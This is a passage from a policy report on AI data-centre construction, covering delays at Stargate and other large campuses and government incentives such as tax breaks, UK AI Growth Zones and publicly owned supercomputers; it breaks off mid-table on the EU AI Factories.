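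The two shortfalls arose partly because Epoch AI changed what it counted or expected. In April it learned that five data centres and a tent-like structure at Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, were not for AI, and cut the site's projected computing from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. In June it expected Meta to reach that lower figure by October, but in late November it listed the site at 770,000. At Fairwater Atlanta, which the developer QTS built for Microsoft, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no growth beyond the 636 MW of IT power that has been running since June. Two more buildings are under construction there, but their tenant is unknown.

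The largest sites have grown very fast despite late openings. Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has 1,475,000, which means capacity at the largest site has doubled about every seven months.

### Stargate in the United States

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank launched Stargate in January 2025 with a target of $500 billion and 10 GW. In September 2025 they named five more sites, which brought planned capacity to 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026, Epoch AI had found work under way at seven American sites. The capacities below are facility power.

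| Site | Planned (GW) | Work began | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Spring 2024 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Summer 2025 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Summer 2025 | On-site |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2025 | On-site gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2025 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 | Late 2025 | Grid |
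| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Grid |
| Total | Up to 9.6 | | |

Abilene is the only one of the seven sites that Epoch AI expected to run any computers in 2026. The six buildings that Oracle has confirmed there total about 0.9 GW of facility power, and all eight would total 1.2 GW. Stargate has therefore opened between 9% and 12% of its planned American capacity. In April, Epoch AI expected five of the other sites to be complete by the end of 2028 and gave no date for Lordstown. For Shackelford County, for example, Epoch AI took the completion dates of ten buildings from state filings and added six months to each for installing and testing equipment, which makes the last one due on 11 November 2028. A delay of more than about seven weeks to that building would push the campus into 2029.

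The New Mexico site is already likely to miss the date. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces the project through state and federal filings. The campus was to run on two gas plants, and the permit applications classed each as a minor source of pollution, emitting less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The state regulator calculated that they could emit 521 and 388 tons, received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and proposed fuel cells, which pollute much less.

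Fuel cells still need gas, and the only pipeline planned for the site had not been built. New Mexico's land office refused it a route across state land in March. In April FERC staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May FERC opened a full review. The contract had called for gas by 15 August 2026. Oracle told investors in June that it would start delivering the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

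If SemiAnalysis is right, almost a quarter of Stargate's planned American capacity will arrive after the rest was due to be finished. The developers chose on-site power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but in New Mexico they had to wait for gas. Other sites share this risk because Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generating capacity, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

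The Abilene expansion that OpenAI dropped is still going ahead under Microsoft, and Epoch AI projected in June that the first chips would be running there in September 2027.

### How much of the 2026 pipeline slipped

Most headlines about delays in 2026 are based on one dataset, in which the market-intelligence firm Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 announced data centres of more than 50 MW. Sightline found that at least 16 GW was due to open worldwide that year, across about 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW had only been announced, although construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline concluded that 30% to 50% of the total was unlikely to open that year. SemiAnalysis reports Sightline's figures for the United States as 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. According to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027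 was under construction.

A July outlook from the energy-data firm Currence, covered in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), repeated the earlier figures of 777 sites, 16 GW and 5 GW. Because it was not a new count, it could not show whether construction had caught up since the winter.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's count of projects under construction is several times too low. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They also argue most of the "delayed" capacity was never going to open in 2026. One example is Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW that year. Its website has little more than a contact page, and satellite images show no work on the site. Over the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its own 2026 forecast by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build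 themselves and less than 5% for those they rent.

SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, and a forecast can be stable without being accurate. But Sightline's own numbers support part of the criticism. If 50% to 70% of the 16 GW opened on time, that would be 8 to 11 GW, and at least 3 GW of it would have to come from sites with no visible construction early in the year. That is hard to reconcile with a construction time of 12 to 18 months, unless Sightline had missed work already under way.

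Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centres scheduled to open within four quarters did so on time, with lower rates for dates further ahead. Similarly, Sightline found that 26% of 110 projects were delayed in 2025, according to Latitude Media (2026). A reasonable estimate is therefore that a quarter to a third of projects with a firm date in the coming year will open late. The shortfall is larger if every announced project is counted. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online.

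The final count for 2026 will not be available until next year, but additions at the largest sites suggest that it will beat the previous record. Axios reported that nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025. Between the end of that year and late November 2026, five campuses (Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle and the two Fairwater sites) together added about 2.7 GW of IT power, or roughly 3.6 GW of facility power, which is more than half the worldwide total for 2025. The 2026 total is still likely to fall well below the 16 GW that developers had scheduled.

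Some of the delays reached the hyperscalers through the companies they rent from. Late deliveries, reported by Fitzgerald, lowered Microsoft's 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, or about 3%. If all of that was for computing hardware, it would have bought about 0.2 GW at Epoch AI's average cost, so the effect on Microsoft was small.

Delays can affect a smaller company much more. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the neocloud Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of the year, starting with 25 MW in July. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 25 MW arrived around October and that no more was ready by mid-December. DataOne put up the shell very quickly with precast walls and factory-made parts, but suppliers delivered equipment late, and the cooling and electrical systems took far longer to install. The first 50 MW building still took only 10 or 11 months, quick by industry standards,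 but Nebius ended the year with a quarter of what DataOne had promised.

### What makes the fast projects fast

An existing building saves the most time at the start. SpaceXAI had chips running in the Electrolux factory within four months, and it began Colossus 2 beside another existing building. But suitable buildings are scarce, and one only helps if the site can get enough power.

Several of the fastest projects had arranged power before construction began. Lancium built its first substation at Abilene in 2022 and expanded it in 2024, so it could supply the first two buildings as soon as they were ready. Crusoe added gas generation in parallel. It ordered ten turbines in December 2024, applied for an air permit the next month, and had built 360 MW by January 2026, according to Cleanview.

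SpaceXAI rented its turbines instead of waiting for new ones. Cleanview reports that the rental company Solaris has committed about 1,140 MW to SpaceXAI, two-thirds of its order book. Few other developers could have done this at the same time, because there would not have been enough turbines left to rent. SpaceXAI also spent $430 million on Tesla batteries in 2025, a small sum compared with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays it for computing. Running turbines without permits saved time too, but led to the legal disputes in Memphis and Mississippi.

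Builders also overlap the phases of a campus. Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images found that when the first Abilene building opened in September 2025, the second was nearly finished, the third had some of its chillers and the fourth had a roof. Building all eight one after another, at 16 months each, would have taken more than ten years, but the whole campus took about 29 months. This approach needs a lot of labour. Cleanview describes thousands of people working around the clock at Abilene, and Microsoft says nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to its first Wisconsin building.

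### Why most projects take longer

Epoch AI's database leaves out most of the projects that fail, because it adds a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a good chance of being finished. It also gives priority to the largest sites. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* notes that projects that break ground are more likely to finish, because their developers have usually secured labour, equipment and money by then. The article counts about 600 GW of proposed American projects still looking for power, against 183 GW with signed utility agreements.

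Averaging only finished sites also understates build times, because it leaves out slow sites that are still under construction. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene took an average of 23 months to reach 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will not reach 1 GW until 2028, nearly five years after crews started clearing the land. Including it raises the average to about 32 months.

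Some of the bias runs the other way, since a 50 MW site needs far less power and equipment than a 1 GW campus and could open sooner. But the time counted for every site also leaves out buying land, getting permits and arranging power. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the time from land purchase to delivery at more than four years in some cases. Abilene's first building opened 16 months after crews cleared the ground for it, but about four years after the city annexed the land.

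## What do tax breaks, public land and special zones add?

Governments can lower the cost of a private data centre through tax breaks, loans and cheaper electricity, or help it open sooner by supplying land, permits and a grid connection. The value of this help depends on how much extra capacity it leads developers to build, which economists call additionality. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the help, so estimates rest partly on judgement, and official estimates for data centres differ widely.

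### Sales-tax exemptions in American states

Most US states let data-centre owners buy servers, chips and cooling equipment without paying sales tax. At Epoch AI's average hardware cost, Texas would waive about $1.6 billion in state sales tax on the equipment for a campus with 1 GW of IT power, and a similar sum each time the owner replaced the chips during the exemption.

Tax breaks have cost some states more than they expected. Virginia, the largest US data-centre market, gave up $928 million in tax revenue in the 2023 financial year, according to its legislature's audit commission. Texas projected that its exemption would cost about $130 million in 2025, then raised the figure to about $1 billion within two years.

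Auditors in two states have estimated how much the exemptions affected where companies built, and their results differ widely. Virginia's commission concluded in 2019 that 90% of the investment by exempted companies would have gone elsewhere without the tax break. A 2022 evaluation for the state of Georgia found that about 70% of the investment there would have come anyway. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend new exemptions, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill.

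The size of the tax break suggests how both could be partly right. A saving of $1.6 billion is about 4% of the cost of such a campus, and roughly what the owner would lose if finished buildings and chips stood idle for six months. The exemption would therefore matter to a developer choosing between two states that can supply power on the same date. If one state could supply power a year sooner, it would probably win the project without offering an exemption.

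Even Virginia's estimate shows only that the data centres would have gone to another state. Each state has a reason to keep its exemption while its neighbours keep theirs, but together the states are mostly paying to change where in the country the same data centres are built.

### Federal loans and land

The US Energy Department lends to power projects that serve data centres. In November 2025 it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the reactor at Three Mile Island, which the company expected to cost $1.6 billion. A month earlier it had guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power, which is rebuilding about 5,000 miles of transmission lines in five states. The government expects to get its money back, but the public bears the risk of default, and the companies pay less interest than private lenders would charge.

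Constellation announced the restart 14 months before the loan, when Microsoft agreed to buy the power. The loan made the project cheaper but can't have caused the decision to go ahead. There is a stronger case that the transmission guarantee has public value, because the lines serve all the utility's customers, not only data centres.

The US Department of Energy has offered land for AI data centres. It listed 16 of its sites in April 2025 and chose four in July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It hoped to have computers running by the end of 2027. In October 2025 the Air Force offered to lease about 3,100 acres at five bases to developers, who would pay for construction.

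Land is a small part of a data centre's cost, so federal sites appeal to developers for their size and, in some cases, the heavy power lines built for nuclear work. The public gives up little if developers pay a fair rent. But a federal lease can trigger an environmental review that a project on private land may avoid, so federal land can be slower to develop. The 10 GW campus planned partly on an old Energy Department site in Ohio joined the federal permitting fast track only in June 2026.

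### Power-station sites in France

France has offered sites through EDF, the wholly state-owned power company. In February 2025 EDF said it had identified four of its own sites, with 2 GW of grid connections in total, and invited developers to compete for them. Old power stations suit data centres because their high-voltage grid connections remain after they close. In late 2025 EDF chose OpCore, a data-centre company linked to the telecoms group Iliad, to develop the site at Montereau, south-east of Paris, at a cost of about €4 billion. By then the offer had not produced any computing capacity.

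EDF gives up land and connections that it could have used for new plants or batteries. In return it can collect rent and sell more electricity, which suits a company with a large nuclear fleet and often more power than France needs. This help costs the state less than a tax exemption, because the state charges for the scarce land and connections.

### What Britain offers in its AI Growth Zones

Britain's programme combines several of these forms of help. The government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the details that November in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). Each zone can support more than 500 MW of data centres, and private companies own and pay for the buildings. DSIT estimated that the package would bring power to a site up to five years sooner and attract up to £100 billion of extra investment.

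Priority on the grid is the most valuable of these incentives. By June 2025 the queue for new demand on Britain's high-voltage network had reached 96 GW, after growing 460% in six months, according to the UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026). About 140 proposed data centres, many of which will never be built, accounted for roughly 50 GW of it, more than eight times what the government thinks the country needs by 2030.

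Ministers proposed two ways to give zones priority for grid connections. Zones could get first claim on capacity freed when a project leaves the queue, and network companies could reserve future capacity at a particular connection point until a zone is ready to use it. DSIT also wants to let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations. Zone projects can use the Connections Accelerator, a support service that looks for workarounds such as increasing the supply in stages, but the government acknowledged that this does not guarantee an earlier connection date.

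Grid priority costs the Treasury almost nothing, but it takes capacity that would otherwise have gone to other users, such as a factory, a housing development or a data centre outside the zones.

The planning changes apply mainly in England, where councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres (House of Commons Library, *Data centres*, 2026). Developers of the largest sites can opt for a decision by ministers instead of the council, and a draft policy sets the threshold at 100 MW with a presumption in favour of consent. *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) calculates that sites above that size account for 73% of the capacity that existing operators plan, compared with 7% of today's capacity. If most developers choose the national route, councils will lose control of most new capacity.

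English councils also have a financial reason to approve data centres. For 25 years, they can keep all the growth in business rates (a tax on commercial property) within a zone, including the share that would normally go to central government. DSIT put this at £5 million to £10 million a year for each finished site.

### The electricity discount

From April 2027 the government plans to cut electricity costs for large data centres in some zones, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. Scotland often has more wind power than its lines to the south can carry. The grid operator then pays wind farms to switch off and power plants nearer the demand to run instead. A data centre in Scotland can use some of the surplus power, and the discount is meant to pass the saving on to the data centre's owner.

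DSIT expects a 500 MW site to save up to £80 million a year, which implies that the site uses about three-quarters of its full power on average. That is realistic, but the saving is small compared with the site's other costs. At Epoch AI's average price, 500 MW of facility power costs about $14.5 billion to build and equip. At the 8% return assumed earlier and $1.30 to the pound, a year's delay costs the owner about £280 million if only the buildings stand idle, and about £900 million if the chips do too.

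The discount also does little to close the gap with American prices. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank that the Commons Library cites, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. If American power costs $75 to $80 per megawatt-hour, as in Epoch AI's model, the difference for a 500 MW site is nearly $0.8 billion a year, about a quarter of its total yearly cost. The discount would remove 8% to 14% of that difference.

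DSIT's claim that other billpayers will not pay more holds only if the discount changes where companies build. If a developer would have chosen Scotland anyway, the same saving would have been made without a discount and could have gone to all customers. A data centre also runs on calm days, when Scotland has no surplus wind power that the grid cannot carry elsewhere.

### Progress in the five zones

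The government had named all five zones by January 2026, and CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists them. The table's sizes for the Welsh zones come from Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*.

| Zone | Plan | Electricity discount | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | About 100 MW at first, up to 500 MW later | None announced | Public landowner seeking a private partner |
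| North East England | Up to ten data centres at Blyth, £10bn | Up to £14 per MWh | Permission granted in March 2025; OpenAI has left a separate project |
| North Wales | 349 MW on Anglesey | None announced | Planned |
| South Wales | About 600 MW at Bridgend | None announced | Planned |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | More than £8bn | Up to £24 per MWh | First phase under construction |

Of the zones, only the North East gets both the English planning changes and the discount. The Welsh zones get neither, so they have only grid priority and help from DSIT's delivery team.

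A public body, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), owns the land at Culham, the oldest zone. It plans to release about 10 acres and 100 MW of existing grid capacity, and has invited private investors to bid for a partnership. Culham Campus (2026) called a 1.4 MW government-funded supercomputer for fusion research an important first step towards the zone.

Lanarkshire has made the most visible progress. In August 2026 the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed £202 million of a £300 million loan package for the developer DataVita, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). DataVita will use the money to expand one data centre and build another. Its managing director said that work was well advanced and that customers had contracted for every megawatt.

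Public help plausibly adds something here. Banks lent billions to smaller developers in the United States when Google backed the rent, but DataVita's only announced tenant is CoreWeave, which is heavily indebted. The state has taken on about two-thirds of the lenders' risk. The £300 million package is small, however. At Epoch AI's average construction cost, it would pay for roughly 30 MW of IT power in a zone meant to support more than 500 MW.

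The power for the rest is less certain. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports a Guardian finding that those behind a Scottish scheme worth the same as Lanarkshire's had misrepresented plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site.

The North East zone shows how existing plans can be credited to a new designation. The government announced the zone in September 2025 with an expected £20 billion of investment. Kamila Kingstone and Susan Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption used freedom of information requests to find out what the figure meant. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a critical account by a writer who advised on their study, reports that DSIT described the £20 billion as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the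 money. Ten data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the zone existed, and no more were planned.

DSIT acknowledged that the developer had supplied the jobs estimate for the North East, and that officials had scaled it down to get the figure of 3,400 jobs promised for Lanarkshire. The North East total includes 400 permanent jobs in the ten data centres.

Critics also object to how ministers designed the policy. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (Kingstone and Hawley) found that 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after the government had decided to designate their areas. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones, but its figures come from official records of meetings. The imbalance in meetings helps explain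 why the policy deals thoroughly with developers' complaints about power and planning but contains little on noise or water.

Most data centres planned elsewhere in Britain are not yet being built. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) cites research by Science Works showing that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction in October 2026 and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the research, said that "demand for UK compute might be low too". If so, faster grid connections would lead to empty data centres.

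The government wants 6 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, and Britain now has about 2 GW of data centres of all kinds. Alexander counts nearly 20 GW of planned or announced projects. If 13% of that is under construction, completing it would bring the total to less than 5 GW. This is a rough estimate because the two counts cover different lists of projects.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from Stargate UK

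OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British neocloud, announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. OpenAI agreed to explore using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. Nscale would supply them from several sites, including Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in the new North East zone. The partners presented the project as a way to run OpenAI's models in Britain for users, such as public services, that might not want their data to leave the country.

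In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing the cost of energy and regulation, and said it would move forward when conditions supported long-term investment. The project has not resumed. By October, BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) described OpenAI as having left the partnership.

The complaint about energy is credible because of the gap with American prices, and because the discount was small and would not have started for another year. The complaint about regulation is harder to assess. AI companies wanted copyright law changed because it affects whether they can train models on published works without permission. CMS noted in February that the government had not yet begun the planned reform.

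But British power was already expensive when OpenAI signed up. OpenAI dropped its Abilene expansion in the first half of 2026, after changing its forecasts of how much computing it needed. In Britain it had only agreed to explore buying capacity, so it could leave easily. A change in its own plans, which no growth-zone policy could have prevented, probably contributed to its decision to leave.

### How Nscale's Essex site lost Microsoft

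Nscale's other prominent British project is a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, north-east of London. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to rent computing there. Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026) gives the planned size as 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips. These would fill 320 racks and draw more than 32 MW, under 3% of the IT power at Colossus 2. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the Loughton site the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre".

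Nscale planned to open the site in late 2026, then delayed it to 2027. According to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026), The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the company could not get the electricity to switch it on. British media later reported that grid officials had told Nscale to expect no power until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out.

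Nscale blamed a London-wide grid problem and said it was still committed to Loughton and looking for other sources of power. According to a person familiar with the companies' contracts, Microsoft remains a large customer elsewhere and Loughton was a small part of those contracts. But the timing was awkward, as *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nscale was preparing to sell shares worth about $3 billion. In its filing for the sale, Nscale listed its dependence on a few customers, mainly Microsoft and Anthropic, as a risk.

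Loughton's failure to get power suggests that grid priority is worth having, but it is not evidence that the zones don't work, because Loughton lies outside all five. Stargate UK is a better test of the zones, because one of its sites was inside a zone and OpenAI left anyway.

Nine days after Microsoft confirmed its exit, the government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which extends help beyond the zones. A data centre that ministers consider strategic can get faster access to the grid if it passes tests on energy costs, local investment, jobs, security and the environment. For example, its facility power must be no more than 1.3 times its IT power, and it must have a plan, agreed with residents, to spend money on the local area. The Commons Library says "exceptionally strategic" sites will be able to run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait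 for a connection. That could suit Loughton, but Nscale would need the turbines, ministers' approval and probably a new customer.

### Should the US government stand behind the loans?

Some American writers think the United States has the opposite problem, plenty of projects but no reliable system for paying for them. The American magazine Palladium published one of the fullest versions of this argument.

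American pension funds and insurers hold enormous sums but face a shortage of the safe, long-lived assets they want. They lend readily to toll roads and power plants through project finance, in which lenders rely on the income of one asset with many customers or a dependable long-term buyer. A data centre fits this model badly because much of its value is in short-lived chips and it often has a single tenant whose plans can change suddenly.

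According to the essay, when OpenAI changed its forecasts at Abilene, nobody had a standard way to handle the change. The contracts did not set a price for leaving early, there was no market for reselling the capacity, and no insurer covered a fall in demand. Morgan Stanley expects the world to spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028, and roughly half of that must come from outside the hyperscalers. Most of that outside money still depends on the credit of the same few companies.

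The essay notes that public charters and land grants helped launch the American railways, while markets developed standard bonds and credit ratings to fund them. It proposes similar tools for computing, including standard contracts, ratings designed for data centres and ways to sell ordinary investors shares in pools of loans. It rejects nationalisation and does not ask the government to cover losses.

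In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment. In November Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said at a conference that a government backstop could lower borrowing costs and let companies borrow more against their chips.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that "there will be no federal bailout for AI" and that other companies would replace any that failed. Friar said she had chosen the wrong word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though he thought governments might reasonably build their own computing capacity.

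A government guarantee would save borrowers up to $2.75 billion a year on $100 billion of loans if it lowered interest rates by as much as Broadcom's promise may have done for Anthropic's chips. Supporters could argue that the country would gain computing sooner, and that the government would pay nothing if borrowers repaid their loans. But the government would have to pay in a slump, when many borrowers defaulted together and second-hand chips sold for very little. Taxpayers would then bear the losses, even though the companies had kept the profits from the good years.

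### The case that developers would build anyway

Lenders financed Anthropic's plans without a federal guarantee and the hyperscalers are still raising their spending, which undercuts both proposals' assumption that a shortage of money holds back computing. Microsoft became the new user of the Abilene expansion, Palladium's main example of a failed structure. The essay is right that the risk is concentrated in a few companies, but that doesn't necessarily mean less gets built.

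If power and equipment are what limit new capacity, cheaper financing could even be counterproductive. Developers would bid up the prices of the same turbines and transformers, and much of the subsidy would go to the companies that sell them.

Research on business incentives in general supports the sceptics. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed the American evidence in 2018 and estimated that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them. Data centres may respond more than most businesses to tax breaks on equipment, because they buy so much of it and can serve customers from far away, but this mainly affects which state they choose. The Three Mile Island loan and the North East zone both came after the companies involved had committed or won permission.

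The argument is weaker where a government controls something that private money can't buy quickly. EDF's spare grid connections and a place near the front of Britain's grid queue could save a developer years, though moving one project up a crowded queue may delay others. Building more lines avoids that problem. Lines and power plants financed by public loans would also remain useful if the AI companies failed. The reactor at Three Mile Island could sell its electricity to other buyers in PJM, while a government that had guaranteed loans for chips would be left with hardware that loses value every month.

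## What have publicly owned AI supercomputers delivered?

Governments can also buy computers for themselves instead of helping companies build them. Most of the AI computers they own are supercomputers, whose thousands of chips share a very fast network so they can all work on one problem. Public laboratories and universities run them, mainly for scientists, who apply for time and usually pay nothing. JUPITER in Germany, the largest in Europe, draws little more than 1% of the power of the biggest private site. Many of the newer machines that European governments have promised are still on order.

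### Three machines, from decision to full use

| | JUPITER, Jülich | Isambard-AI, Bristol | National supercomputer, Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | June 2022 | September 2023 | October 2023; cancelled August 2024; funded again June 2025 |
| Contract | October 2023 | Autumn 2023 | Due early 2027 |
| First use | Trial running from May 2025 | 2024, with the first 168 chips | Due in the first quarter of 2028 |
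| Full use | November 2025, except one section | July 2025 | No separate date |
| First promise | Installation from 2023 | Summer 2024 | Installation from 2025 |
| Cost | €500m | £225m | Up to £750m |
| Chips | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Not yet chosen |
| Power | Up to 17 MW | About 5 MW | 24 MW |

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers with member countries, owns JUPITER. It paid half the cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025), a talk from the centre that runs the machine, gives most of the dates. Schöne's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* gives the start of trial running.

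The contract for JUPITER came 16 months after Jülich was chosen to host it, and the tender took nine of those months. Bidders had to show how fast their machine would run 12 research programs, only two of which were for AI. The centre ranked the offers mainly by how much work each machine would do over its lifetime, with some allowance for energy use. This is a careful but slow way to spend public money. After the contract, JUPITER needed 25 more months to reach one exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second. Amazon also needed 25 months to take New Carlisle from cleared land to 1 GW of facility power, more than 40 times JUPITER's.

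JUPITER's speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Its measured speed of one exaflop is for the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations need. AI can use much less precise 8-bit numbers, for which Herten and colleagues give a speed of more than 40 exaflops. EuroHPC JU advertises up to 80, a figure that assumes the chips can skip zeros in the data. Measured in H100-equivalents, the unit used for private sites, JUPITER has between 20,000 and 24,000, under 2% of the figure for Colossus 2. It still came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Entry is voluntary, and the largest private AI sites don't appear in the ranking.

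JUPITER's design also included a section of about 1,300 computers with processors from SiPearl, a European chip company. SiPearl's chip was late, so JUPITER opened without that section. ITdaily's *European Jupiter Supercomputer Inaugurated with Exascale Performance* notes that the main components of the working part are all American. In December 2025 the centre still described the missing section as coming soon.

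Bristol was quicker, with the university and the manufacturer HPE putting Isambard-AI in prefabricated units and opening the whole machine 22 months after the decision, though about a year later than first promised. It supplies most of Britain's AI Research Resource, a pool of public computers for AI research. The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) puts the pool at 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 and promises more than £1 billion to raise that to 420 by 2030. If the UK measures AI exaFLOPS the same way as EuroHPC JU, which advertises 80 for JUPITER, the target equals about five JUPITERs, or at most 125,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

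### The US Energy Department's machines

The US Energy Department has built bigger machines than Europe has, but it has also had long delays. Its three exascale systems, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, reach between 1.0 and 1.7 exaflops. Based on the node counts in Herten and colleagues' comparison, each has between 38,000 and 64,000 graphics chips. The department first ordered a much smaller version of Aurora for 2018. Intel repeatedly delayed its chips, the department changed the design, and Aurora passed one exaflop only in 2024.

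Companies put up much of the money for the newest machines and share the computing with the department's scientists. The government gets machines sooner than its own budget would allow, but it gives up part of the time on them, so they are only partly public. In October 2025 the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would supply Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia chips, in the first half of 2026, and later Solstice, with 100,000. AMD would supply Oak Ridge in Tennessee with Lux in early 2026 and Discovery in 2028. The delivery dates are targets from the announcements and don't show when scientists got access.

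### Edinburgh's cancellation and return

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale supercomputer, at a planned cost of £800 million. Labour won the July 2024 election and shelved the project that August, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, saying its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025 the government revived the project with up to £750 million (UK Government, *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer*).

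This is an example of political risk. Ministers could stop the Edinburgh project without paying a penalty because they had signed no contract with a supplier. Private customers also halt projects, as OpenAI did with the Abilene expansion and Stargate UK. Microsoft took over the Abilene site, but no other buyer was going to pay for a national research computer in Edinburgh, so that project waited until ministers changed their minds.

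The cancellation lasted ten months, but the delay is much longer. Installation was originally planned to start in 2025. Under the July 2025 roadmap, the machine was due to come online in 2027. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run it, launched the tender at the end of July 2026, 13 months after funding was restored. It expects to announce the winner in early 2027 and begin the service in the first quarter of 2028.

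EPCC's Edinburgh site has had a power supply of about 30 MW since 2020, which is enough for the 24 MW machine and its cooling. Private developers usually have the money and wait for electricity, but this project waited for a decision and a tender. Work on the building began in earnest in 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), and the steel frame was complete by September. EPCC says the building is on schedule.

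Researchers will also face a gap between national machines. The current one, ARCHER2, was to close in November 2026. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, wrote that UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, had "inexplicably" decided to close it more than a year before its replacement arrives. In its roadmap, the government had promised multi-year funding to prevent this kind of break. Parsons sees one benefit in the delay, which has given scientists time to adapt their programs to graphics chips.

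### The EU's 19 AI Factories

An AI Factory combines a public supercomputer with training, data and expert help, and is open to start-ups and smaller companies as well as researchers. EuroHPC JU chose seven in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six more in October 2025. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 13 "antennas", national centres that give local users remote access to a machine in another country. Agence Europe's *Six new AI factories added to Europe’s artificial intelligence development network* (2025) reports that €2.6 billion has been committed, which is less than the four largest hyperscalers now spend in a day and a half.

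All 19 EuroHPC AI Factories were supposed to have their machines in 2026. Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites* gives the end of 2026 for the first seven, and ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025) gives 2026 for the next six. EuroHPC JU (2025) set the same year for the remaining six, less than 15 months before the end of 2026.

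| Position | Number | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| New machine running | 2 | Jülich (JUPITER), Greece (DAEDALUS) |
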